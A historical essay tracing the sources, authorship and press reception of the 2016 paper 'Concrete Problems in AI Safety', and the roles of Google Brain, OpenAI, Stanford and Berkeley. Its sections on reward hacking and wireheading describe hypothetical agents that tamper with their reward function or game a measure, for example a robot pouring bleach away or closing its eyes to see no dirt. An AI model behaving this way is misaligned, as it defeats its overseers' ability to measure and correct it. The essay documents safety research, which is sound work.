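Much of the rest of the section concerns methods that need fewer assumptions, and Stanford's influence there is unusually clear. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) contains the abstract of Liang's project, which the Future of Life Institute supported in the same 2015 round as Christiano's, with a recommended grant of $255,160. Liang proposed to make systems robust to changes of context and to learn the process behind the data from partial supervision. He warned that failures are often silent, and proposed to detect them while a system was running so that it could switch to a reasonable fallback.

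Concrete Problems in AI Safety covers many of the same topics. It recommends "partially specified" models and discusses how to detect silent failures and what a system should do after detecting one. It also discusses the method of moments, which Liang's abstract proposed for learning from partial supervision. This method fits a model to averages in the data, so the statistician need not describe the whole distribution. For example, suppose that y is a straight-line function of x plus noise that averages zero at every x. A statistician can find the line without knowing anything else about the noise, and the line remains correct when the mix of x values changes.

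Econometricians had worked on such models for decades, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites papers from as early as 1949. (One of its citations for the method is to a chapter on economic sociology, almost certainly by mistake.) The paper describes the approach as promising but says machine learning researchers had done little to develop it.

To detect failure, Concrete Problems in AI Safety drew on unsupervised risk estimation, which estimates a system's error rate from unlabelled data. The paper cited an unpublished 2016 paper by Steinhardt and Liang, and credited the formal problem to Pinar Donmez and others in 2010. A system facing completely unfamiliar data cannot answer correctly, but it may still be able to detect that its error rate is high.

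Comparing the answers of three systems can sometimes show how often each is wrong, even when no right answers are known. Suppose the systems answer yes-or-no questions, each is right more often than not, and their errors are independent of one another and of the right answer. Define a system's edge as twice its accuracy minus one. For any two systems, twice their rate of agreement minus one equals the product of their edges. If systems 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, systems 1 and 3 on 66%, and systems 2 and 3 on 62%, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The edge of system 1 is the square root of 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, which is 0.8, so it is right 90% of the time.

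This calculation works only if the systems' errors are independent. If all three systems misunderstand the same accent, they will agree on wrong answers and seem more accurate than they are. The methods the authors cite are more general, but they also need some assumption about how errors are related.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then suggests thinking of machine learning in terms of "contracts", which are requirements that software must meet. Most learning systems have only a brittle, implicit contract that they will work if the data in use has the same distribution as the training data. That condition is rarely met and hard to check. Steinhardt had raised a related problem in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015). He said that computer scientists could verify simple contracts, such as keeping a number within a range, but lacked the mathematics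 to state complicated ones about the real world.

Steinhardt was not the only source for this idea. Concrete Problems cites 2015 talks by Liang and by Léon Bottou of Facebook, and a 2014 paper by D. Sculley and other Google engineers on the hidden maintenance costs of machine learning. Steinhardt's essay had also cited the Google paper, so an idea from Google could have reached the authors through Stanford as easily as through their own colleagues.

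The bibliography supports the impression that Steinhardt had a large part in this section. Liang wrote or co-wrote five of the works listed, and this section cites all five. Steinhardt wrote or co-wrote four works in the whole bibliography, more than any other author of the paper. The acknowledgements do not mention Liang, whose work is one of the paper's main intellectual sources. But citation counts are only indirect evidence, and no document records who drafted the section.

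Amodei gained practical experience at Baidu, where he worked on speech recognition. His paper on that work, *Deep Speech 2*, is dated December 2015, the month OpenAI launched, but he had probably left for Google by then and done most of the work earlier. Training on many kinds of speech, as he had done, avoids the need to calculate weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will work on a kind of speech nobody thought to include.

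### Side effects and reduced impact

For side effects, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites one direct predecessor, Stuart Armstrong's 2012 piece *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*. It describes Armstrong, who was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as having informally discussed a version of the problem under the heading of "low impact agents". The words "help needed" in his title suggest that the work was still at an early stage.

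The basic idea is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it changes the world more than it needs to. This requires a definition of change, and the simplest is the distance between the current state of the world and its state when the agent started. But a robot with this penalty would also resist changes it didn't cause. If a colleague moved a chair, the robot could improve its score by putting the chair back.

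A better penalty compares the state that follows from the robot's plan with the state that would have followed if it had stood still. The colleague moves the chair either way, so the chair doesn't affect the penalty, but a vase that the robot knocks over still counts. Doing nothing can also cause harm, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Concrete Problems in AI Safety therefore suggests comparing the plan with a policy already known to be safe, even if that policy does the job less well. The result also depends on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan could count as constant or as always changing.

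They also considered penalising an agent's influence over its environment, whether or not the agent used it. For example, a robot shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to pour it. For this they borrowed "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent's possible actions determine what happens next. Other researchers, including Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende of DeepMind in 2015, had used empowerment to encourage agents to gain influence. Concrete Problems in AI Safety proposed using it to discourage them from doing so.

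Concrete Problems in AI Safety explains why penalizing empowerment would not quite work. A button that cuts power to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. If somebody writes down an agent's every move, the agent has a great deal of empowerment but may have almost no impact. An agent might also break a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

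Another approach came from Berkeley, where Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. In this approach, a person and a machine work together towards the person's goals. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" pointed out that side effects are bad only when somebody minds them, so an agent that understood what people wanted would not need a separate penalty for them. It described such an agent as still a long way off.

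Concrete Problems in AI Safety proposed learning a penalty for side effects from many tasks and then transferring it to new ones, an idea that seems to have been the authors' own. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture. The authors described separating side effects from the rest of the task as the novel part. An early statement of the problem came from Oxford, while most of the proposed remedies were adaptations of existing tools or new suggestions.

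### Reward hacking and wireheading

*Concrete Problems* described reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of whatever produces its reward. For example, an agent that plays a board game for points could tamper with the sensor that counts them. Most earlier work on the subject was theoretical. Mark Ring, at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, and Laurent Orseau, at AgroParisTech in Paris, described the delusion box in 2011. Daniel Dewey wrote about learning what to value that year and about designing rewards in 2014, when he was at the Future of Humanity Institute. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University, proposed a way to avoid wireheading in May 2016, a month before *Concrete Problems* appeared.

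Concrete Problems in AI Safety discusses a defence called "model lookahead", which shows what these theorists were working on. Suppose a robot can earn one point a minute by cleaning an office for 100 minutes, or can rewrite its reward function to give itself ten points a minute. If it chooses the plan that will earn the most points, it will tamper with the function, because that earns 1,000 points and cleaning earns 100. If it judges both plans by its present reward function, tampering earns nothing because the office stays dirty. The paper compares this to a person who would probably enjoy an addictive drug after taking it but doesn't want to become an addict. It cites related work by Bill Hibbard in 2012 and by Everitt and others in May 2016.

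This defence works only if the agent can foresee that its plan involves tampering and its present reward function is sound. A robot rewarded for seeing no dirt can get its reward by closing its eyes, without rewriting anything. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for more general causes, many of them outside the literature on wireheading.

Goodhart's law comes from economics. It holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Concrete Problems in AI Safety gives the example of a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies. Ordinarily, a robot that cleans more uses more bleach, but this one could earn its reward by pouring the bleach down the drain. The advertising system example came from Bottou's work. A demonstration that a player could run arbitrary code from inside a Super Mario game showed how many unexpected ways there might be to exploit a complicated system.

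The authors argued that so many examples in different fields, which some designers might have seen as unrelated mistakes, suggested a few common causes that researchers could study. This argument and the broad definition are probably their main contribution to work on reward hacking, since they had no general solution and much of the material was already available. They also consulted the theorists. Orseau gave them detailed feedback, and they thank Dewey, among others, for discussions and comments.

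### Safe exploration

Of the five problems, safe exploration is the one to which the six authors contributed least. They called it arguably the most studied of the five, described only the main lines of research, and referred readers to two existing surveys, including one published in 2015 by Javier García and Fernando Fernández of Carlos III University in Madrid.

One line of research changes what the agent tries to maximise. Suppose a daring policy earns 10 points on 99% of attempts and loses 500 on the rest, while a cautious one always earns 4. The daring policy averages 4.9 points, so ordinary RL favours it. An agent that maximises its worst result would choose the cautious policy. Other methods penalise variation in the reward or limit the probability of a very bad outcome. Concrete Problems in AI Safety noted that nobody had yet tested these methods with deep neural networks.

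Another line of research keeps the agent in situations where it can recover from mistakes. A small drone can experiment freely when it is high above the ground, because a person or another control program will have time to save it. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel, at Berkeley, made this idea precise in 2012 by defining safety as staying in a region where the agent can reverse its actions. Abbeel later became an adviser to OpenAI, but he did this work more than three years before the company was founded. Concrete Problems in AI Safety also mentions a related 2012 method for verifying the behaviour of unpredictable systems, which Steinhardt developed with Russ Tedrake of MIT.

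Engineers often avoided the problem by writing a rule for each danger they could foresee, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it flew too low. The authors thought this would fail for an agent running a power grid, because no one could list every possible catastrophe in advance. They mainly wanted to extend the existing methods to such agents.

### Sources by date and institution

None of the main sources is an OpenAI publication. The next table compares their dates with OpenAI's launch on 11 December 2015. Some of the later sources came from research already under way, and the date of Christiano's essay is uncertain.

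| Problem | Main earlier source | Institution | Date | Before OpenAI's launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Armstrong on reduced impact | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2012 | Yes |
| Negative side effects | Hadfield-Menell and others on cooperative inverse RL | UC Berkeley | 2016 | No |
| Reward hacking | Ring and Orseau on the delusion box | IDSIA and AgroParisTech | 2011 | Yes |
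| Reward hacking | Dewey on the design of rewards | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2014 | Yes |
| Reward hacking | Everitt and Hutter on avoiding wireheading | Australian National University | May 2016 | No |
| Scalable oversight | Christiano's project on counterfactual oversight | UC Berkeley | 2015 | Yes |
| Scalable oversight | Christiano's essay on semi-supervised RL | His own blog | By June 2016 | Uncertain |
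| Safe exploration | Moldovan and Abbeel on reversible actions | UC Berkeley | 2012 | Yes |
| Safe exploration | García and Fernández's survey | Carlos III University, Madrid | 2015 | Yes |
| Distributional shift | Shimodaira on importance weighting | Institute of Statistical Mathematics, Tokyo | 2000 | Yes |
| Distributional shift | Steinhardt's essay | Stanford | June 2015 | Yes |
| Distributional shift | Amodei and others on speech recognition | Baidu | December 2015 | Same month; most of the work was earlier |
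| Distributional shift | Steinhardt and Liang on unsupervised risk estimation | Stanford | 2016 | No |

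## OpenAI's founding and its part in the paper before publication

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, knew four of the paper's six authors before OpenAI existed. He wrote in *My path to OpenAI* that when he left the payments company Stripe in 2015, he asked two friends who worked in AI, Amodei and Olah, how to learn the subject. He also got back in touch with college friends who had gone into the field, including Christiano and Steinhardt.

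The post is undated, but Brockman mentions how much Stripe had grown in the year since he left, so he probably wrote it around mid-2016, close to the paper's release. He doesn't mention the paper, so he had no obvious reason to invent the friendships.

Brockman told a similar story in September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, though he now remembered starting with one person in the field, who introduced him to others. He also said he had run a weekly reading group at Stripe on AI safety, which was "more philosophy at the time". People were questioning whether OpenAI took security seriously when he gave the interview, so he had an incentive to stress how early he had cared about safety. But in the older post he had already called safe human-level AI the one problem he could imagine working on for the rest of his life.

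Karnofsky also counted four of the authors as friends of Open Philanthropy, possibly the same four. Schulman and Mané do not appear in Brockman's account.

### The dinner in the summer of 2015

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, was already planning an AI laboratory. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of messages made public through the lawsuit between Musk and Altman and through OpenAI's own blog, includes one from 25 May 2015 in which Altman asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", since it seemed good for someone other than Google to build the technology first. On 24 June, Altman proposed starting with seven to ten people, and Musk agreed. Altman also called Brockman that June and told him that the laboratory's purpose was to build safe human-level AI.

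About a month later, by Brockman's account, Altman set up a dinner in Menlo Park, California. Amodei, Olah and Christiano were "on the list", along with Musk, Sutskever, Altman and a few others. So half of the paper's future authors were invited to the dinner that led to OpenAI, though Brockman does not say whether everyone on the list came.

Big Technology reported that Musk invited Amodei, whose team at Baidu was falling apart, to the dinner. Amodei considered joining the new organisation but was unsure and went to Google Brain instead. Brockman credits Altman with the dinner, but Altman and Musk were planning the laboratory together, so either could have invited Amodei.

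In 2017, Amodei told Wiblin that he had not been present at OpenAI's founding. This is consistent with the other accounts if he meant the launch in December 2015, when he had probably been at Google for about three months. The dinner conversation was about whether to start a laboratory, and Brockman did not volunteer to work on it full-time until the drive home.

The date of the dinner is uncertain. "About a month" after June suggests July. World Trade Scanner's *Ego, Fear and Money*, a reposted press account, puts the dinner a few weeks after Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page stopped speaking, soon after a party that summer. That could mean August, but the quarrel is a poor reference point because Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dated it to 2013. Late July would fit Brockman's account best, since Musk had agreed to Altman's plan only on 24 June. The choice of month matters little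 to the history of the paper, because Amodei had probably not yet started at Google in either one.

Brockman remembered that the guests discussed the state of the field, how far off human-level AI was and what it might take to get there. They talked mostly about what kind of organisation could best make AI beneficial. They decided that it had to be a non-profit at the cutting edge of research, and that hiring the best researchers for it from scratch was "not obviously impossible". He does not mention them discussing particular safety problems. The dinner connects the paper's authors to OpenAI's founders, but it gives little reason to think either group took its research ideas from the other.

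### Schulman's authorship

Schulman's authorship is OpenAI's clearest contribution. He could have worked elsewhere. In February 2016, Brockman told Musk by email that DeepMind had offered "John", evidently Schulman, $250,000 a year and that he thought he could easily get $300,000. OpenAI had first offered each member of its founding team $175,000 a year, then raised each offer by $100,000 the day after the launch. At $275,000 a year, a month of Schulman's time would have cost OpenAI about $23,000, but nobody has said how long he spent on the paper.

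No one has said what he wrote, either. The clues Amodei and colleagues left about who did what concern only Amodei, Olah, Christiano and Steinhardt.

The most visible sign of Schulman's influence on Concrete Problems in AI Safety is a citation of his 2015 work at Berkeley on policy gradients. These are RL methods that directly adjust an agent's behaviour in the way that seems to increase its reward. Earning ten points after a move means little if the agent would usually have earned ten from that position anyway, so good policy gradient methods estimate how much reward to expect and compare the result with that estimate. The paper cites his work because this estimate closely resembles a reward predictor. Schulman may have pointed out the resemblance himself, but anyone who knew his work could have done so.

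Schulman's specialty suggests where he was most useful. The authors concentrated on RL agents, and pole balancing and Atari games were familiar tests in his field. They also had to judge which experiments were likely to succeed, and he was well qualified to help. However, Christiano had thought about semi-supervised RL in more detail, and Amodei had some practical experience with it by the time he gave his talk.

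Christiano and Brockman signed OpenAI's announcement, but Schulman, the only author listed in the paper as being at OpenAI, did not. Christiano may have been the main link between the project and OpenAI, or he may just have been willing to write the post.

### Christiano's grant and his work at OpenAI

Besides Christiano's grant from the Future of Life Institute, the acknowledgements mention that he did "a minority" of his work as a contractor for Theiss Research, a non-profit research organisation, and at OpenAI. Theiss and OpenAI together therefore accounted for less than half of his work, and OpenAI for only part of that. The wording is unclear about whether he was also a contractor at OpenAI and how he divided his time between the two organisations.

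A rough calculation gives a similar limit for OpenAI's share of the whole paper. If all six authors had worked the same number of hours, OpenAI would have supported Schulman's sixth of the work and less than half of Christiano's sixth, or less than a quarter in total. Amodei and Olah presumably did more than average, which would reduce OpenAI's share further. The share would be higher if Schulman had done an unusually large amount of work, but his place as fifth of six authors gives no reason to think so.

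Hours worked are a crude measure of contribution, since one good idea can matter more than weeks of writing. Christiano probably supplied more of the ideas than readers would expect of a fourth author. But his main idea was already part of his grant project in 2015. OpenAI may have given him time to develop it or write it up, but cannot have paid him to come up with it. The Future of Life Institute has a better claim to have funded his part in the paper.

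Neither Christiano nor OpenAI has published the dates of this early work. OpenAI didn't name him in its launch announcement, so he probably began there in the first half of 2016, while the authors were writing the paper. The arrangement confused outsiders from the beginning. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* described him, like Brockman, as an OpenAI researcher.

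### Comments from OpenAI's staff

Among the 29 people whom the authors thanked, Sutskever, Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and Ian Goodfellow had some connection with OpenAI.

Sutskever's contribution was probably the largest, because he was one of nine people who gave "detailed feedback and suggestions". As research director, he was also OpenAI's most senior scientist. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not say what he suggested or whether the authors followed his advice. The nine also included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Norvig and Corrado of Google, so OpenAI had no special place among those who gave detailed feedback.

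The authors may have approached Sutskever as a former colleague. According to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026), Musk personally recruited him from Google and called him "the linchpin" of OpenAI's success. Sutskever hesitated for a long time. On 11 December 2015, about an hour before Altman expected the launch announcement to go out, Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given a solid yes. Sutskever and Amodei therefore probably overlapped at Google for about three months that autumn.

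Brockman, Zaremba and Goodfellow are in the larger group, which the authors thanked for "helpful discussions and comments". Brockman and Zaremba had been at OpenAI since its founding. Brockman had started to learn deep learning only the year before, so he probably helped more with the presentation or the collaboration than with the technical sections.

Goodfellow's comments are harder to assign. On 21 February 2016, when he was still at Google Brain, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was interviewing him. Brockman called him "the best person on Brain" and expected Google to fight to keep him. Goodfellow moved to OpenAI in 2016, but he could have discussed the paper with Amodei and Olah before he left Google. Credit is difficult to divide between the two laboratories because they were hiring from each other while the authors wrote.

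The authors thanked the Google Brain team as a whole but only individuals at OpenAI. This may reflect where the two leading authors worked more than any judgement about OpenAI, but it fits the other evidence that the company played a minor part.

### Safety tasks in OpenAI Gym

OpenAI Gym is a toolkit for testing RL agents on a shared collection of tasks. In the announcement of 21 June 2016, OpenAI called the paper's problems very practical and added, "we've already seen some being integrated into OpenAI Gym". If this was accurate, somebody had begun to turn the problems into software by the day the authors released the paper.

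Christiano and Brockman did not name the tasks or the people who wrote them. Their phrase "being integrated" suggests that the work was unfinished. "We've already seen" would be a slightly odd way to describe their own programming, so they may have meant other contributors. Whoever did the work had probably seen a draft or talked to an author, unless they were already working on similar problems.

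Semi-supervised RL is the most likely candidate, because a programmer only has to hide the reward in most episodes of an existing task. A test for side effects takes more work, because the programmer has to build a world that contains things to break and measure the damage without letting the agent see the measurement. Otherwise, the agent will learn to avoid a stated penalty.

The toy experiments Amodei mentioned in his talk may have used the tasks in Gym, but neither he nor OpenAI linked the two. Whatever was added to Gym in 2016 must have covered only a small part of the paper, because the field still lacked a comprehensive set of safety environments in 2017.

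Gym also came too late to explain why the authors favoured small experiments. It appeared in 2016, but researchers had been able to test agents on Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment since 2013. OpenAI could make the proposed experiments more convenient, and the announcement suggests that someone was already using Gym for them, but they did not require Gym.

### OpenAI's launch statement and the paper

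The OpenAI founders' ideas about safety mostly concerned who would control AI. If OpenAI had shaped the paper's framing, those ideas ought to appear in the text.

Brockman and Sutskever wrote in the launch statement that AI should be an extension of individual human wills. They wanted a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Amodei and colleagues asked how a system could do harm even when its designers meant well, and left aside who should own AI and how widely people should share it.

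OpenAI's launch statement comes closest to the paper's subject when it warns about the damage human-level AI could do if "built or used" incorrectly. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deals only with systems that people build incorrectly, and its argument does not depend on human-level AI.

The word "safely" in the copy of the launch statement that Conn posted is weak evidence of a connection, because it limits how widely people should share AI and does not suggest how they should build it. The word was almost certainly in the original statement, since MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the day after the launch. But it is missing from the two draft openings that Musk and Altman exchanged on 8 December. Someone may have added it in the three days before the launch, or it may have come from another draft.

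The founders expressed the same concern with control in their private emails. In June 2015, Altman wrote that a future in which AI empowered individuals "seems the safest". In November, he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2016, a correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In March, Brockman suggested telling *Wired* that many agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check.

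These emails cover much of the period when the authors were probably writing the paper, but neither the paper nor its five problems comes up in them. However, the emails come from a few leaders and became public because of a dispute over control of OpenAI, so they contain more about governance than research. Schulman and Sutskever could have regularly discussed reward hacking with the other authors without any record of it in these emails.

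The paper's wording is much closer to Google's announcement than to OpenAI's launch statement. Olah opened the Google post by saying he believed AI would probably be "overwhelmingly useful and beneficial for humanity", and the paper's introduction contains almost the same phrase. Both also include the complaint that earlier discussions had been too speculative. Olah helped write both, so the similarity is unsurprising, but it does not prove that he chose the paper's wording. OpenAI's launch statement contains nothing like these passages.

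OpenAI might have had more influence on the paper's attention to RL. Brockman recalled in 2026 that in November 2015 the founders had imagined an agent that learned to use a computer from the pixels on its screen, with a keyboard and mouse. Such an agent could take many kinds of action and so do many kinds of damage. People with that plan would have understood the paper's concern with increasingly autonomous agents. But the authors also pointed to recent successes in Atari games and Go, most of them from DeepMind, and Amodei had his own reasons for using RL, so the paper's attention to RL can be explained without OpenAI's plan.

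### One circle and several laboratories

A shared circle of friends explains the connection better than direct influence from OpenAI. Brockman was friends with four of the authors before either the paper or the laboratory existed. Three future authors were on the guest list for the dinner, and within about a year all three had worked on the paper, two of them as its leading contributors at Google. OpenAI did not have to introduce them to each other or persuade them that AI safety mattered.

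But the same circle also produced OpenAI's launch statement, which described safety very differently, so the circle does not explain the paper's approach. The accident framing must have had a more specific source, such as Steinhardt's essay or Amodei's experience with speech recognition. No document shows how Schulman or Mané joined the group.

OpenAI may still have made it easier to arrange a paper across several laboratories. In November 2015, Brockman told Musk that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as "a neutral group, looking to collaborate widely". He hoped to shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any particular company. He also thought this was the best way for OpenAI to become a leading research institution. When the paper was announced, Christiano and Brockman were similarly keen on collaboration, saying they were particularly excited that the work crossed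 institutions and inviting others to propose joint papers. Schulman would therefore have had little reason to expect objections when he joined a project led from Google.

Relations between OpenAI and Google were competitive. According to R&D World, Musk has testified that a quarrel with Page over AI helped motivate him to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone there. In February 2016, Musk wrote that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". That month, Brockman was trying to hire Goodfellow away from Google Brain, and the authors may already have been working on the paper.

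Musk also wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that talented researchers would take notice. He seems to have had a technical advance in mind, and nothing connects his request to *Concrete Problems*, though a paper with Google Brain could have helped. The collaboration went ahead despite the competition for staff, probably because the authors knew and trusted each other. *Concrete Problems* also had authors from Stanford and Berkeley, so it would have crossed institutional boundaries without OpenAI. OpenAI added a second company-like laboratory with famous backers, which would have been useful if the organisers wanted credible names from several places, as Olah apparently remembered.

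The public evidence most strongly supports the view that Concrete Problems in AI Safety and OpenAI involved a shared circle of people. It is plausible that OpenAI's existence helped the paper somewhat, but there is little evidence that OpenAI shaped its framing. Unpublished records could change this assessment.

| Record | If OpenAI shaped the framing | If both grew from one circle | If OpenAI made a joint paper easier |
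|---|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts | The accident framing appears after OpenAI staff get involved | The framing is already in Amodei and Olah's early notes | The framing changes little when Schulman joins |
| The invitation to Schulman | The organisers ask him what the paper should cover | The invitation comes through a mutual friend | The organisers mention the value of another laboratory's name |
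| Christiano's agreement with OpenAI | OpenAI asks him to help plan the paper | He is already working on it with friends | OpenAI gives him time to work with Google |

The shared circle and the easier collaboration could both be real, so some of these findings would support both. The drafts would be the most useful, particularly if they included Sutskever's comments. Steinhardt's essay came before OpenAI's launch, so the drafts are unlikely to show that the engineering approach began at OpenAI. They might still show that Schulman or Sutskever persuaded the other authors to drop a problem, add an experiment or give RL more space.

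## Publication, press coverage and criticism

Google and OpenAI wrote their announcements for different readers. On Google's research blog, Olah phrased each of the five problems as a question and used a cleaning robot for most of his examples, so readers who knew no machine learning could follow. He called the problems "minor issues today" that would become important in future systems. At OpenAI, Christiano and Brockman explained four of the five using reinforcement learning agents, such as one that has to explore without ever falling off a ledge. They acknowledged that many machine learning researchers wondered how much safety research was possible yet, and hoped the paper would draw more people into the field, "whether at OpenAI or elsewhere".

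Olah wrote on Google's blog, and Christiano and Brockman credited Google Brain with the leading role, so a journalist working from either post could reasonably write a story about Google.

### Who got the headlines

Most journalists wrote about Google. In a sample of eleven news items and blog posts, eight have Google in the headline, and none of those eight headlines mentions OpenAI. Typical examples are Engadget's *Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now* (2016), Gizmodo's *Google's AI Safety Rules Are Way More Boring Than Asimov* and Popular Science's *Google Has A List Of The A.I. Behaviors That Would Scare It*. International Business Times and eWeek also led with Google.

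Crowe (2016) did the same in *Google's Top 5 AI Safety Concerns* for The Robot Report, as did Splinter in *Google scientists are tackling the most dangerous AI out there*. The eighth is MacSurfer's *Google*, a reposted news item about how to build a cleaning robot that doesn't cheat.

The other three headlines are less informative, but the articles clearly attribute the paper. MIT Technology Review referred to it as "Google's new paper". Boing Boing's *Cataloging the problems facing AI researchers* (2016) credited "a group of Google AI researchers and some colleagues". Dice's *Breaking Down Problems with A.I. Safety* (2016), an article for technology workers, instead presented the paper as "the next OpenAI initiative" and put Google Brain second.

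OpenAI's place in the text varied more than its place in the headlines.

| Item | Main credit | How OpenAI appears |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review | Google | Last in a list of contributors, introduced through Elon Musk |
| eWeek | Google | A collaborator, with two quotations from its announcement |
| Crowe | Google | First of three collaborators |
| Splinter | Google | Last of four institutions |
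| MacSurfer | Google | Second of four institutions, as "Elon Musk-backed" |
| Dice | OpenAI | The leading institution, introduced through Musk and Peter Thiel |

Dice's odd attribution arose because its writer had evidently started from OpenAI's announcement. In that announcement, Christiano and Brockman listed safe exploration first. Olah, on Google's blog, kept the paper's order, which begins with side effects, and so did Boing Boing. Dice used OpenAI's order, quoted OpenAI's website, and told readers about OpenAI and its Gym toolkit before getting to the paper.

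If OpenAI's name had attracted the press, more editors would probably have put it in their headlines. In the interview that Conn published that August, Amodei also connected the press coverage with the paper's appearance on Google's research blog. He already worked at OpenAI by then, so he had no obvious reason to play down its part.

Earlier that June, DeepMind and researchers at Oxford had released a paper, with no OpenAI author, on interrupting an AI agent safely. Reporters called the method a "kill switch", and both eWeek and International Business Times mentioned it when they covered *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Google could evidently get coverage for safety research without OpenAI, though the comparison is rough because a kill switch makes an easier news story than a list of research problems.

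OpenAI most likely added to the coverage through Musk. Three of the six items in the table introduced OpenAI by naming him, and MIT Technology Review also mentioned his comparison of work on AI to "summoning the demon". His involvement gave reporters something to contrast with the paper's household examples.

The sample is small, with only eleven items, all in English and still online. A headline shows which name an editor expected readers to recognise, which may not be why the editor ran the story. Judging by this sample, OpenAI probably wasn't the main attraction, but that doesn't rule out a smaller effect, such as persuading a few editors that the collaboration was unusual enough to report.

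Concrete Problems in AI Safety dealt with ordinary accidents, and this clearly affected the tone of the press coverage. Engadget found Google's fears adorable, and Gizmodo joked that the researchers had "for some strange reason" chosen a cleaning robot over a superintelligence that wanted to enslave people. Popular Science was more alarmed and told its readers that the list might scare them too. Amodei said in an interview that the press had understood the paper better than he expected, which is a fair description of most of the articles cited here.

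### Early responses from researchers and funders

The most useful endorsement came from Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had criticised warnings about AI as too vague for scientists to work with. He told MIT Technology Review that the paper's authors were "the right people asking the right questions", but added that time would tell about the answers. Amodei repeated only the first half of this remark in his August interview. Even with that reservation, Etzioni was one of the readers the authors most needed to persuade, and he accepted that they had described problems researchers could study.

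People already worried about advanced AI also welcomed the paper. In the Future of Life Institute's notice, Krakovna called it a milestone and thought its problems were relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. She also revised its classification, grouping safe exploration with distributional shift as cases where a system has to extrapolate from limited training data or uses an inadequate model. This fits distributional shift better than the abstract's grouping does. She described the list as comprehensive but probably not exhaustive.

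On LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed AI risk for years, a commenter on *[LINK] Concrete problems in AI safety* liked that the robots' failures did not resemble the Terminator films and thought this might lead some people to take them more seriously. Others in the thread soon began discussing whether anyone could confine a superintelligence to a sealed computer.

Karnofsky recommended the paper on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a major grant-maker, to anyone who wanted to judge whether risks from advanced AI were tractable. He also described it as a guide to the research his organisation would be most excited to fund, which gave researchers a practical reason to read it.

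Karnofsky was open about his friendship with four of the authors. He, Steinhardt and Amodei had met the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 to discuss its strategy, according to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The page also describes Steinhardt and Amodei as science advisers to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence of how an independent reader would have judged the paper, though it is good evidence of what his organisation wanted to fund.

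MIRI was developing its own machine learning agenda in 2016. The project's leader described it in a talk, published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The aim was to train a system smarter than people to carry out a large task, such as curing cancer, with some human help. The speaker assumed that future systems would resemble stronger versions of existing ones and asked what would go wrong as they improved.

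Some of the results were close to *Concrete Problems*. Suppose a programmer trains a system to recognise cats using pictures of house cats and dogs, then shows it a picture of a wild cat. MIRI wanted the system to detect that its training had not settled whether a wild cat counts as a cat. One existing method, "Knows What It Knows" learning, keeps every model that has done well so far and compares their predictions. If the models put the chance that the picture shows a cat at 95%, 90% and 30%, the estimates differ too much, so the system refers the picture to a person. If the estimates are all about 90%, the system classifies the picture itself.

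This is a version of the distributional shift problem. The method depends on the demanding condition that the correct model is among the candidates. If it isn't, the candidates may all agree on a wrong answer. The method also works only for very simple sets of models. The MIRI speaker described *Concrete Problems* as a more empirical agenda, aimed at problems that researchers could study with current methods and perhaps demonstrate in current systems.

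### Citations and later attributions

Two years after its release, Sodhani (2018) called *Concrete Problems* one of the most important pieces on AI safety, and later critics treated its five problems as a standard list. But citations don't show how much each institution contributed. A researcher who cites the paper for reward hacking cites all six authors, without identifying who supplied that section. Citation counts also include citations by critics, so they measure attention more than approval.

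Dividing the citations equally among the six authors does not help, because OpenAI's share would depend on how affiliations are counted, even though the work is the same. OpenAI would receive one-sixth based on the printed affiliations, or two-sixths based on employers in August 2016, by which time Amodei had moved there. Counting every author who worked at OpenAI at any time would add Olah and Christiano and raise its share to four-sixths.

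Descriptions of Amodei and Christiano also began to mention their new jobs at OpenAI. On 30 August 2016, the page for Conn's podcast introduced Amodei as the paper's lead author, "who now works with OpenAI". That introduction did not mention Google, but Conn said in her spoken introduction that he had published the paper while at Google Brain. The MIRI speaker credited an idea about oversight to Christiano, calling him an "OpenAI researcher". Both labels were accurate, but a reader who knew only an author's new job could easily assume that the paper came from OpenAI.

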